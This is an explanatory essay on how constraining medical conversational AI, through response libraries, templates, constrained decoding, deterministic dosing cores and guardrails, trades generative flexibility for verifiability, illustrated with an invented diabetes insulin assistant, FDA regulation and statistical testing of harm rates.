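# Trading generative flexibility for verifiability in high-stakes conversational AI

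## What is gained and lost when a conversational system is constrained

A conversational AI system is software that people question in ordinary language and that answers the same way. Most current systems use a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text, to compose each reply anew. This approach, called free generation, means the system can respond to a question that nobody foresaw, in words that suit the person who asked. But nobody has read the reply before the user does. That hardly matters for a recipe or a film recommendation, but in medicine a wrong reply can injure someone, so developers and regulators want evidence about what a system will tell people before it is released.

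The most direct way to get such evidence is to constrain the system. A developer can restrict it to a response library, a finite set of answers that qualified reviewers have approved before release, or freeze the software so that last month's test results still apply to this month's product. Either step makes the system easier to check but usually less useful.

Our example is an invented assistant for adults with type 2 diabetes, a disease in which the body responds poorly to insulin, the hormone that clears sugar from the blood. Some of these patients inject insulin and adjust the dose to their blood sugar readings. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which mostly does its damage slowly, but too much can lower it so far within hours that the patient loses consciousness. The assistant explains the disease, gives dose instructions and recognises emergencies, and it holds 50,000 conversations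 a month. All its numbers are illustrative, but the product is realistic. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has cleared UpDoc, an insulin app for the same patients (FDA, *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*). The assistant's harm rate is the share of conversations in which it gives an answer that could injure the user. At 50,000 conversations a month, even a harm rate of one in 10,000 means five such conversations every month.

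### How a language model composes a reply

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the conversation so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until it draws a token that marks the end. After "Take your insulin", the token "before" might have a probability of 0.4 and "with" 0.3, and the rest of the sentence will depend on which token is drawn. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. At temperature zero, it always takes the most likely one.

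FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) describes a generative model's output as reflecting probabilistic predictions about how words and other elements of the training data relate, and some of that data may have nothing to do with the subject at hand. The model does not choose from a list of permitted sentences, and no step in the process tests whether a sentence is true. The same process produces both correct replies and fluent but false ones, which the field calls hallucinations.

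With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^100, or 10^500, possible sequences of 100 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but even if only two tokens made sense at each step, there would still be 2^100 possible replies, or about 1.3 × 10^30. If every person on Earth read one per second, reading them all would take about five trillion years.

A system can, however, have a huge number of possible inputs and still be checkable. A small program that takes a single 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, but an engineer can sometimes prove a fact about all of them in a few lines, because the program's rules are short and legible. No comparably short argument is available for a language model, whose probabilities depend on billions of learned numbers called parameters. Nor has anyone defined "unsafe dosing advice" precisely enough to use in such an argument. The remaining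 option is to test the model by trying it out, which is difficult because both the questions and the answers are open-ended. FDA noted in 2024 that a slight change of phrasing can produce a different response, and called it "unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input".

### What "verified" can mean

When a developer describes a conversational system as verified, the word may stand for any of several quite different achievements.

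The plainest gain is that someone has read every output, which is possible only with a response library. If the diabetes assistant has 400 approved answers and a clinician spends ten minutes on each, the reading takes about 67 hours, and afterwards patients can receive only sentences the clinician has seen. But the clinician approves each answer without knowing the situation of the patient who will receive it. "Take your usual dose tonight" is unobjectionable by itself but dangerous for someone whose blood sugar is already too low. Giving an approved answer in a situation it does not fit is a selection error, and the clinician cannot learn how often this happens by reading the library. Nor can the clinician read every possible conversation, since ten replies in a row from a library of 400 can run in about 10^26 ways. A library therefore narrows the open-ended part of the problem to matching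 answers to questions, but does not eliminate it.

A developer can also bound the rate of harm without knowing every possible reply, by having graders examine a sample of conversations. A system that gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of producing none in 3,000 independent test conversations. If graders find no dangerous answers in a test of that size, the developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below roughly one in 1,000. For the diabetes assistant, that would allow up to 50 harmful conversations a month. The claim also depends on the test conversations resembling real ones and on the graders noticing any harm.

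Proof is stronger, and narrower. Suppose ordinary rule-based code sets the insulin dose. It takes the current dose *d*, adds two units when the readings are too high, and never goes past a maximum *M* that the patient's clinician has entered:

new dose = min(*d* + 2, *M*)

The new dose is the smaller of *M* and another number, so it cannot exceed *M*, whatever the value of *d*. This holds for every patient on every day, and proving it requires no sampling. Code that makes the consequential decision and always gives the same output for the same input is called a deterministic core. The proof covers only the formula. If the clinician typed the wrong maximum, or the patient said twelve units and the speech recogniser registered twenty, the code will apply its rule correctly to a wrong number.

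These achievements do not rank neatly from weak to strong. A proof about the dose formula gives no evidence that the assistant recognises an emergency, and a decent sample of realistic conversations is much better for that purpose. A team that calls its system "verified" tells a reviewer little unless it also says which part it checked and in which of these ways.

### Limiting the answers and fixing the version

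Restricting what a system may say and fixing the version that says it are separate decisions, and either can exist without the other.

Limiting an assistant to approved answers and keeping its behavior stable are separate safeguards. Suppose the diabetes assistant can give only its 400 approved answers, but the language model that matches answers to questions belongs to another company, which updates it every few weeks. Patients will never see an unapproved sentence, but a question that brought up the right answer in March may bring up the wrong one in April, even though the developer has changed nothing. If the developer instead freezes its own copy of a model, along with its instructions and settings, and lets it generate freely, the assistant will not change between March and April, but it can still tell a patient something that no clinician has ever read.

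Limiting the answers determines how much a check can cover, but the result stays valid only while the version is fixed. Once the supplier swaps the model, a harm rate that the developer measured by sampling no longer describes the current product. The model is only one of the parts that can change. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a health law firm's summary of FDA's recent thinking, also lists the prompts (standing instructions to the model), document retrieval, the guardrails that filter inputs or outputs, the logic that ties the components together and the user interface.

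The losses also differ, and those from limiting a system to approved answers appear immediately, in individual conversations. Suppose a patient writes that she has injected her evening dose twice by mistake and plans to fast tomorrow. The library has an entry on double doses and another on fasting, but neither is adequate for the two together. Because no approved answer fits, the assistant must use its fallback, such as declining to answer or passing her to a person. A freely generating model could address both facts in one reply, and might well get it right. According to Hall Render, FDA recognises personalised output and better handling of novel inputs among the benefits of generative devices. Leaving the patient without an answer also raises a safety concern, since she may guess what to do.

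The disadvantages of a fixed version appear only after release, when a better model is available but the product still runs on the old one, or when the team discovers that the assistant fails to recognize a certain description of very low blood sugar. That fault remains until someone has tested and approved a fix. Freezing is not always the cautious option, because it preserves known mistakes along with known successes.

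### Locked and adaptive algorithms

Medical regulators had to deal with changing software before conversational products raised the issue. Their vocabulary comes largely from the FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. The FDA called an algorithm locked if it always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. Its examples were static look-up tables, decision trees and complex classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories).

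An adaptive algorithm, by contrast, changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. FDA divided this process into two stages, learning, for instance from new cases, and updating, which puts the new version into service. The same input may therefore give different outputs before and after an update. The change might be meant to suit a particular hospital's patients or a particular physician's preferences.

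A manufacturer could still revise a locked algorithm by hand and validate the result. In 2019, the AI software that the FDA had cleared or approved was typically locked, and changes beyond the original authorisation were likely to need a new review. Predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), in which the regulator authorises listed changes in advance, later eased this burden.

The definition of a locked model requires that it give the same result each time and that it not change over time. It is hard to see how a look-up table could meet one condition without the other, but a language model can easily stay constant and still give different results. If every parameter is frozen and the temperature is above zero, a model asked twice whether alcohol is safe with insulin will probably give two different replies, although it has learned nothing in between. FDA kept both conditions in its 2024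 glossary, on the ground that a locked model's parameters or configuration cannot be updated. Fixed parameters do keep the model from changing, but they do not guarantee identical replies when software draws the tokens at random.

The definition is defensible if the random numbers count as part of the input, since the same input then gives the same result, at least in principle. This is useful to an engineer who wants to reproduce a fault, but it does little for a patient, who never sees or controls those numbers.

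Exact repeatability is less useful in conversation than in most software. A dosing table receives the same inputs again and again, so a tested entry will be used many times. The input to a language model is the whole conversation so far, and two patients seldom write the same one. Even if we know that the assistant always gives the same reply to the same conversation, we can infer almost nothing about how it will answer the next patient, who phrases things slightly differently. A more useful notion for a conversational product is a locked version, a system whose model and other named components stay fixed until someone approves a change. Whether such a system gives identical replies is a separate question that needs testing.

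The 2019 categories also fit poorly when a product depends on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that often comes from another company. If the supplier replaces the model, the product's behaviour changes, but the product has not adapted in FDA's sense, because it has not learned from its own use. FDA noted in 2024 that such models may be locked or unlocked, depending on how their developer deploys them, and that it had not yet authorised any unlocked AI-enabled device.

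### Medical devices and FDA's 2026 discussion paper

In US law a medical device is, roughly, an instrument, machine or similar article intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, and software can be one. The intended use has to be identified first, because it determines whether a product counts as a device. It is the product's general purpose, judged by the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. The manufacturer's claims, the product's design and the circumstances of sale can all be evidence of that intent. A marketing submission is the evidence the manufacturer sends to FDA before selling the device. For low to moderate risk devices, it is usually a 510(k) notification, which compares the product with one already legally on the market, or a De Novo request if no such product exists. High-risk devices need premarket approval, and the lowest-risk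 ones generally need no review. The diabetes assistant gives patients individual dosing instructions, so it is among the products that FDA means to oversee.

Free generation makes a product's intended use harder to determine. FDA gave the example of an app in which a user enters a herb and a drug and reads what the literature reports about taking them together. FDA generally takes no action on such an app because it considers the risk low. The same app built on a generative model without adequate controls might invent an interaction or recommend a different combination as treatment. That recommendation would give the product a medical function that its maker never claimed.

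FDA has not decided how it will handle this. On 18 August 2026 it released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for future submissions. FDA also left open whether its current legal powers would cover the approaches the paper describes. The paper consists of discussion and 26 questions (as counted in Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*) on subjects including risk, premarket testing, monitoring and foundation models. The comment period closed on 19 October, and *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), put the number of comments at more than 500.

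Many companies had expected draft guidance rather than a discussion paper. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or several years away, noting that an action plan followed the 2019 paper only in 2021 and the key guidance came years after that. Lenz, who advises device makers, argues that a test's acceptance criteria ought to derive from a statement of what the device must do, and that FDA did not discuss how a manufacturer should write that statement for a product whose outputs vary. Until someone does, a developer can collect any number of the assistant's replies and still lack an agreed standard for passing or failing them.

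## Designs that limit what the system can say

A developer can build an assistant that cannot give most open-ended replies, even without an agreed standard for judging them. Designs range from a fixed script to an unrestricted language model, and a single message can show how they differ. Suppose a patient who injects long-acting insulin every evening writes to a diabetes assistant at seven in the morning: "Took my 20 last night, woke up at 62 and shaky. Same again tonight?"

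She means 20 units of insulin and a blood sugar of 62 milligrams per decilitre. Doctors usually count anything below 70 as low, and shakiness is a typical symptom. She needs something sugary at once, though she hasn't asked about that. She also needs an answer about tonight's dose, and "yes" is probably wrong.

### A scripted decision tree

A decision tree works from menu choices and entered values instead of interpreting free text. For example, a patient taps "My insulin dose" and enters her latest glucose reading, 62. Every reading below 70 leads to a question about symptoms, and she taps "Shaky". That branch ends with instructions to have something sugary, check again in 15 minutes and call the clinic before her next injection.

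A tree that asks six questions with four options each has 4^6 = 4,096 routes, and a program can follow all of them in seconds. It can confirm that every route ends in an answer and that no reading below 70 leads to "take your usual dose". Testers can cover numerical entries by trying the values on either side of each cutoff, because the rules use only a few cutoffs. The clinician also reads each answer together with the choices that lead to it, whereas the entries in a response library are read without that context.

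None of this shows that the patient entered the right number or that the tree contains the right questions. If the tree's author had not thought to ask for a reading on the dose branch, the program would still find no fault in any route, and the system would tell this patient that she can inject as usual. Someone whose problem is not on the menu has to pick the closest option or give up.

### Selecting from a response library

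A language model can spare the patient the menu without writing any of the answer. She types freely, and the software looks for the approved answer that fits best:

1. Classify the message *x* into a category, such as emergency, dosing, general information or out of scope.
2. Score every approved answer *a* in that category. The score *s*(*x*, *a*) runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a better fit.
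3. Take the highest-scoring answer *b* and check whether *s*(*x*, *b*) ≥ *t*, where *t* is the confidence threshold that the developer has chosen for the category.
4. If it is, show *b* word for word. If not, use the fallback.

The patient's message ends with a question about her dose, so the model may well classify it as dosing. Suppose "Take your usual dose tonight" scores 0.81 and "Ask your clinic before changing your dose" scores 0.78. With a threshold of 0.75, she receives the first answer, which is dangerous even though a clinician approved every word of it. The right answer, an entry on treating low blood sugar, is also in the library, but the developer filed it under emergencies, so the classification mistake excludes it before the software scores the answers and applies the threshold.

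The developer can reduce this risk by running a separate emergency check on every message and by falling back when the two highest scores are close together. A score of 0.81 means that the answer is right 81% of the time only if the developer has adjusted the scores to match how often answers are correct on a large set of labelled messages.

Raising the threshold cuts selection errors but sends more patients to the fallback. With invented but plausible figures for 50,000 messages a month, the trade might look like this:

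| Threshold | Messages answered | Selection errors | Messages sent to the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47,500 | 1,900 | 2,500 |
| 0.7 | 40,000 | 400 | 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 25,000 | 50 | 25,000 |

If the fallback is a nurse who spends five minutes per message, the messages in the middle row would take about 830 hours a month, or five full-time nurses, and those in the bottom row would take about thirteen nurses. A fallback that only declines to answer costs nothing to run, but it would leave a shaky patient with no help.

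Fallbacks can also improve the library. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, passes questions it cannot answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a consensus answer. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that this process adds to the system's knowledge base over time.

An engineer can prove that a select-or-fall-back system never shows a sentence from outside the library, because the last step only copies text. They can also prove that a score below the threshold always triggers the fallback. But a language model produces the classification and the scores, and the developer can only estimate their error rates from a sample of messages.

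### Approved templates and constrained decoding

A template has blanks, or slots, that the software fills in, so it can include the patient's own reading, which a fixed answer cannot: "Your reading of [reading] is low. Have [amount] grams of fast-acting sugar and check again in 15 minutes." The clinician approves the wording and a rule for each slot. Here the reading must be a whole number from 20 to 69 and the amount must be 15 or 20, so the template can produce 100 different messages. Ordinary code checks the values against these rules before the patient sees the message.

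The model still has to put each number in the right slot, and the patient's message contains two, a dose of 20 units and a blood sugar reading of 62. If the model swaps them, it records a reading of 20 and a dose of 62 units. A rule limiting doses to her prescribed maximum of 40 units would catch this error. But if another patient injects 90 units and wakes with a reading of 60, the swap produces a normal reading of 90 and an unremarkable dose of 60. Both values pass their range checks, and the low blood sugar goes unnoticed. Comparing the dose with the patient's record would help, as would asking the patient to confirm both numbers.

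Developers often get a model to fill slots by constrained decoding, which restricts the tokens the model can produce. The developer first writes down the permitted form of the output, for instance a record with a whole number for the reading and one entry from a list of symptoms. At each step the model computes its usual probabilities. A small program then works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted record, sets the probability of all the others to zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to one:

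*p*′(token) = *p*(token) / (sum of *p* over all permitted tokens)

The software draws the next token from these new probabilities. As long as the model finishes its output, the record will always have the right form, so the code that receives it will never get a record with a missing field or a word in place of a number.

Constrained decoding guarantees that the output has a permitted form, but not that it is correct. Suppose the permitted symptoms are "shaky", "sweating" and "none", and a patient writes that her lips have gone numb. Without the constraint, the model would give 90% of its probability to words about numb lips, 6% to "none", 3% to "shaky" and 1% to "sweating". Constrained decoding removes the 90% and scales up the rest, so there is a 60% chance that the record will state that she has no symptoms. An unconstrained model would most likely have produced text that the code could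 not process, and somebody might have noticed. The list therefore needs an entry such as "other" that leads to the fallback.

A medical note can follow the required format and still be inaccurate or incomplete, as Google's experience shows. In the study by Vedadi and colleagues, a language model interviewed actors playing patients and then wrote up each case for a physician, using constrained decoding to enforce the sections of a standard clinical note. The notes had a confabulation rate of 12.5%, counting content that did not match the conversation. In one case the model missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so ranked an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The format also accepts "N/A" in the section for measurements, and the model often left that section empty even though the actors had temperatures and blood pressures to report.

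Clinicians who did the same task misremembered at similar rates, 21% for physicians and 14.3% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that the rigid format prevented some errors, such as mistakes that build up over several turns, but they did not test this by removing the format.

### A deterministic core: the UpDoc insulin device

A deterministic core can calculate a patient's next dose, which slot filling alone cannot do. A language model or other conversational software collects the facts and passes on the result. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared on 23 December 2025 (K253281), is a public example of a conversational interface around such a core.

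According to the company's summary of the device, attached to the FDA's clearance letter (FDA, 2025), a clinician first sets up a plan for each patient in a web portal. The plan specifies the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets, the algorithm for adjusting the dose and what to do about low or high readings. Patients report their readings, meals, doses and symptoms by voice, chat or keypad, and can also connect a glucose meter. The cloud software, which consists of a Conversation Service (named the UpDoc Agent) and a Clinical Service, computes the insulin instructions from the parameters that the clinician entered.

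Unless the clinician specifies otherwise, a single adjustment can change the dose by at most 20%. For the patient who took 20 units, tonight's dose would be between 16 and 24. The software can raise a dose only every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, but it can lower one daily. Repeated reductions prompt a review by the clinician.

UpDoc records whether the patient has symptoms and looks them up in the plan, but does not diagnose them. If the plan covers shakiness, the software may lower her dose, or it may lock and tell her to seek medical attention. It can also tell her to eat something sweet if the plan provides for that. If she reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the software always locks and sends her for medical help. This is a sensible default for a finite list because it keeps the software from raising a dose while an unforeseen symptom is unexplained.

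An engineer can check these rules exhaustively or prove them correct, but again only for the facts as recorded. If the conversational software records 162 instead of 62, the code treats the reading as high, which counts in favour of more insulin. The dose could rise only if the software also failed to record "shaky", because the symptom lock would otherwise block the increase.

A language model that is free to word the final instruction can turn 16 units into 60, so it is safest for code to insert the number into an approved template. The FDA documents do not specify how UpDoc words its instructions.

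The evidence behind the clearance was modest. UpDoc tested the software under IEC 62304, an international standard for medical device software, and tested its cybersecurity. It also ran human factors studies in which patients and clinicians attempted the critical tasks. FDA concluded in its decision summary that users could operate the device without errors that would endanger patients. The participants included adults with varying experience of technology and diabetes management, but neither document gives their number or how often the voice and chat interface recorded a wrong value. UpDoc's founders had earlier run a trial of a voice assistant at Stanford, but the company did no clinical testing for the clearance.

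FDA could accept this because the 510(k) route only required the company to show that UpDoc was substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an insulin dose calculator that patients operate by keypad and that was already on the market. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists UpDoc as a drug dose calculator and shows that the review took 85 days.

### Whether FDA cleared a language model

Neither the clearance letter, with its attached summary, nor the decision summary uses the term "language model". Both describe voice and chat interfaces and name the UpDoc Agent, but that description would also fit an older system built from speech recognition and scripted dialogue. Under one requirement, later changes must preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic".

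On 25 June 2026, six months after the clearance, UpDoc (2026) announced the clearance as the first for medical software that uses patient-facing large language models. The law firm Steptoe accepted this, writing that the language model handles the conversation and that UpDoc got through FDA "by keeping the model away from the decisions". But in September the trade publication MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. A spokesperson for the US Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, told the publication that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but not yet a generative one. The article quotes UpDoc's chief executive praising FDA's discussion paper but does not mention the company's claim.

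These statements may not conflict. FDA may not count a device as generative when the language model only records data and relays instructions, or the announcement may concern a different version from the one FDA reviewed. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps device makers through FDA review, raised the second possibility on the day of the announcement. *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, by the law firm McGuireWoods, links the claim to the December clearance, as Steptoe does.

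Some indirect evidence suggests that the product contains a language model. Innolitics cites press reports from 2024 that UpDoc used several, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's MedLM. It also found a patent in which a language model manages the conversation while a clinical algorithm sets the dose. These sources do not establish what is in the version that FDA cleared. The public record does not include any model name, version, prompt or temperature setting.

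Most likely, the company and the department are counting different things. Either way, the clearance shows that FDA will accept conversational data entry around a dose calculator without a clinical trial. It is poor evidence that FDA has examined a language model and found it safe. Innolitics expects the main risk in this kind of product to be that the model extracts or routes the wrong facts, and FDA has published nothing about how well UpDoc avoids these errors.

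The Nixon Law Group, quoted in DHInsights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026), considers UpDoc's clearance a possible blueprint because keeping the conversation separate from the decision engine seems to make validation easier. The separation makes the decision engine easier to validate but not the conversation, although fewer of the conversation's errors can affect the dose.

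### Free generation with a check before release

A deterministic core suits decisions that fit a formula. When a patient describes an unfamiliar pain, no formula is available, and a developer may prefer to let the model write freely and have other software, a person, or both check each draft before it goes out.

Google built a version of its medical interviewer AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) that asks patients about their symptoms but leaves all individualised medical advice to a physician. Vedadi and colleagues define such advice as a diagnosis or management recommendation that applies to the particular patient. One model conducts the interview. A second model, the guardrail, checks each reply for advice before it goes out and rewrites it if necessary, up to three times. After the interview, the system drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A physician reads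 both alongside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

To test the guardrail, three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations. All three agreed on 80% of the turns, so the boundary of "advice" is uncertain. The reference labels came from the two students who agreed most often, and the guardrail matched those labels 95.96% of the time. This overall accuracy does not measure what share of the turns containing advice the guardrail catches, which is what a developer needs to know. If only 4% of the turns had contained advice, a check that let everything through would have scored 96%.

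The main experiment used 60 invented cases. For each one, an actor consulted the guardrailed AMIE, a physician near the start of independent practice, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold advice. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who had produced them, and a separate group of physicians rated the results.

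| | Guardrailed AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individualised advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Listed warning signs asked about | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, as scored by software | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message accepted by the reviewing physician, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
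| Favourable rating for overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

The raters found no definite breach in the six consultations where AMIE did not clearly withhold advice. In one borderline case, AMIE suggested that the patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. However, only one person rated each consultation, which is a limitation because even the trained students often disagreed.

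The comparison with clinicians makes AMIE look better than it is. Physicians learn to form and discuss a diagnosis as they take a history, and these participants had no training in withholding one or in consulting by text. All the authors also worked for Google. But the system ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model that is now well behind the best models, so it might do better with a current one.

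The physicians' edits improved the diagnosis in 4 of the 60 AMIE cases and made it worse in 13. Raters judged that the physicians had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. The physicians did consistently correct confabulations, according to the researchers' qualitative review, and they spent about 40% less time than physicians in an earlier study had needed for a full text consultation. But they described the editing as mentally demanding. A physician's approval establishes that a qualified person took responsibility for the message, which the law often requires, but not that the message is right or even better than the draft.

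A more basic problem is that the guardrail would remove "Have something sugary now" for the patient with a reading of 62, because it is a recommendation tailored to her. She would answer a series of questions and then wait for a physician. Some physicians in the study wanted more ways to act on a case, including one for calling an ambulance. A product of this kind therefore needs an emergency route that bypasses the queue, preferably with text clinicians have approved in advance. Faster review would help less. A general practitioner rates every reply from Mo, a medical chatbot from the French company Alan, within 15 minutes, but that is a long time for someone whose blood sugar is falling.

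A physician can instead watch the conversation as it happens. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of AMIE, which could discuss possible diagnoses with the patient. In the study, 100 real patients of a Boston clinic chatted with it before their urgent care appointments. A physician followed each chat by video link, ready to interrupt if the patient was in danger or distress or asked to stop, and corrected any errors with the patient afterwards.

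The physicians never had to stop any of the 100 chats. This is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true stoppage rate of about 3%, and the study excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health complaints. Each patient also needed one physician's full attention, which defeats much of the purpose of automation.

### Free generation alone

With no library, core or check, the language model's reply goes straight to the patient. That reply may be the best of any design here. It can tell her to treat the low reading first, explain that last night's dose may have been too high, ask whether she skipped dinner and suggest what to say to her clinic. Or it may answer the question she asked and tell her 20 units is fine as long as she eats breakfast. The developer can estimate from a sample how often each kind of reply occurs, but cannot show that the second will never occur.

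A developer can write "never give dosing advice" into the prompt, and the model will usually comply, but the instruction does not guarantee it. Vedadi and colleagues gave AMIE this kind of instruction but considered it insufficient, because worried patients press for a diagnosis and a model trained to be helpful may give one. They therefore added a guardrail.

FDA wrote in its August 2026 discussion paper, quoted by DHInsights, that evaluation methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not be appropriate for generative devices. Companies mostly offer generative tools for purposes that do not require FDA's authorisation. In 2024 the glucose-sensor maker Dexcom added a generative feature that gives users personalised wellness recommendations, and MedTech Dive reports that the company did not consider a premarket submission necessary. FDA has also admitted some generative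 products to a pilot programme that exempts them from premarket authorisation while their makers collect real-world data. One of them, from Limbic, is an AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone.

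## Testing constrained and open-ended systems

If the diabetes assistant generates replies freely, its developer has to sample conversations to show that dangerous replies are rare. A response library lets the developer read every reply in advance, but finding cases where the assistant selects the wrong one still requires sampling. The library therefore reduces testing less than it seems to, mostly by making replies easier to grade.

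### How many clean conversations are enough

Let *p* be the harm rate. One conversation is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, so if conversations are independent, all *n* of them are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

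*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that the harm rate is below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 conversations without a harmful answer. That rate would still mean up to five harmful answers a month. Stricter limits soon become impractical to test. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a limit of one failure in a billion requires roughly three billion runs without a failure.

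Published safety tests use far fewer than 30,000 prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight public sets of prompts that try to draw harmful replies from a model. The largest has 2,100 prompts. If a model gives no harmful replies to any of them, the upper bound on its rate of harmful replies is 0.14%, or one in 701. On a set of 313, a model that responds harmfully to one such prompt in 1,000 would give no harmful replies 73% of the time.

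A test that allows no failures can also fail a good system. If the true harm rate is 1 in 30,000, three times better than the target, the assistant has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 conversations without a harmful one. Allowing one harmful conversation raises the test size to about 47,000 conversations, and allowing two raises it to about 63,000. *CORE-RL* (2026), on programs that learn by trial and error, shows a similar increase in test size at a laxer standard. Showing with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5% takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, or 105 with two.

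The developer has to decide before testing how many failures to tolerate. A team that patches each fault and starts a new test until one has no failures may pass by luck. If the patches leave the failure rate at 1 in 10,000, each test has a 5% chance of passing, and ten tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one pass.

Researchers are looking for ways to measure rare failures with less computation. According to *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 2,000 runs per model typically produce no failures, so they can't show whether further training made failures rarer. The ALE method shifts the model's probabilities back towards the bad behaviour, counts the resulting failures and uses them to estimate the original rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) steers generation towards harmful outputs to find a firm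 lower bound on the probability of harm. A high lower bound is a good reason to reject a model, but approving one for release requires an upper bound. Both methods also manipulate token probabilities, and a developer who rents a model may not have full access to these.

Constraints can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose ordinary code handles nine in ten conversations, and engineers have proved that no harmful answer can occur in those. A harm rate of 1 in 1,000 in the remaining tenth is low enough to keep the overall rate at 1 in 10,000, and 3,000 conversations from that tenth without a harmful answer would show it. This reduction depends on the conversational software recording the facts correctly.

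### What reading the library leaves untested

Suppose the developer has expanded the library from 400 answers to 1,200. Two reviewers per answer means 2,400 reviews, or 400 hours at ten minutes each. Grading 30,000 conversations at the same pace would take 5,000 hours, nearly three years of full-time work for one clinician.

To measure selection error, the developer needs realistic messages that played no part in building the selector. Clinicians mark which approved answers would be acceptable for each message, the software makes its choice, and the developer calculates

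selection error rate = answered messages with an unacceptable answer / all answered messages

In the earlier example, a threshold of 0.7 led to 400 errors among 40,000 answered messages, a rate of 1%. Measuring such a rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 answered messages. If one selection error in 20 could injure someone, the assistant would give 20 dangerous answers a month, four times what a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 allows, even if every sentence in its library were correct.

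Showing that a selector makes dangerous selections less than once in 10,000 trials takes 30,000 clean trials, as many as a freely generating system needs, because the rule of three does not depend on how a system produces its answers. But the selector's grading is easier to reuse. Its output is always one of 1,200 numbered answers, so the clinicians' marks serve as an answer key, and a program can score the next version in minutes. A new version of a freely generating assistant writes new sentences, which someone has to grade again.

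Missed emergencies need a separate test because a random sample contains few emergencies. If 0.5% of messages describe an emergency, 3,000 random messages include about 15. An assistant that recognises all 15 could still be missing 18% of emergencies. The developer should deliberately collect messages that describe emergencies. If the assistant recognises all 300 messages in such a set, that figure falls to 1%, although emergencies that testers invent may be easier to recognise than those that frightened patients describe.

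False alarms also matter. If the assistant handles 50,000 messages a month, including 250 real emergencies, and raises an alarm on 2% of the harmless ones, it sends about 1,000 people a month for help they do not need. Hall Render reports that the FDA is considering both kinds of error, since needless escalation can burden clinics, make patients anxious and erode their trust.

Approved answers can also mislead in combination. The assistant tells a patient with a reading of 62 to have some sugar and check again in 15 minutes. She does so, reports 74 and asks about her injection. The assistant replies that her reading is in range and she can take her usual dose. Each answer is reasonable alone, but together they lead her to inject a full dose soon after an unexplained low.

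Reviewers cannot check every pair of answers, because 1,200 answers form 1.44 million ordered pairs, which would take 240,000 hours to read. They can read the pairs that come up most often in test conversations. For the most dangerous combinations, a rule in ordinary code is better, such as one that blocks every "usual dose" answer for 24 hours after a low reading. Engineers can prove that the rule always applies once the software has recorded the low reading.

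### Correlated turns

All these sample sizes assume independent trials, and the turns of a conversation are not independent. If the assistant takes 62 for 162 in the second message, every later reply may rest on the wrong number. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household, and they correct for it with this formula:

effective sample size = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

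Here *N* is the total number of turns, *m* is the number of turns per conversation and *ρ* measures how strongly failures cluster within conversations. The turns are independent when *ρ* = 0, while at *ρ* = 1 all the turns of a conversation succeed or fail together, so ten turns from one conversation provide no more information than a single turn.

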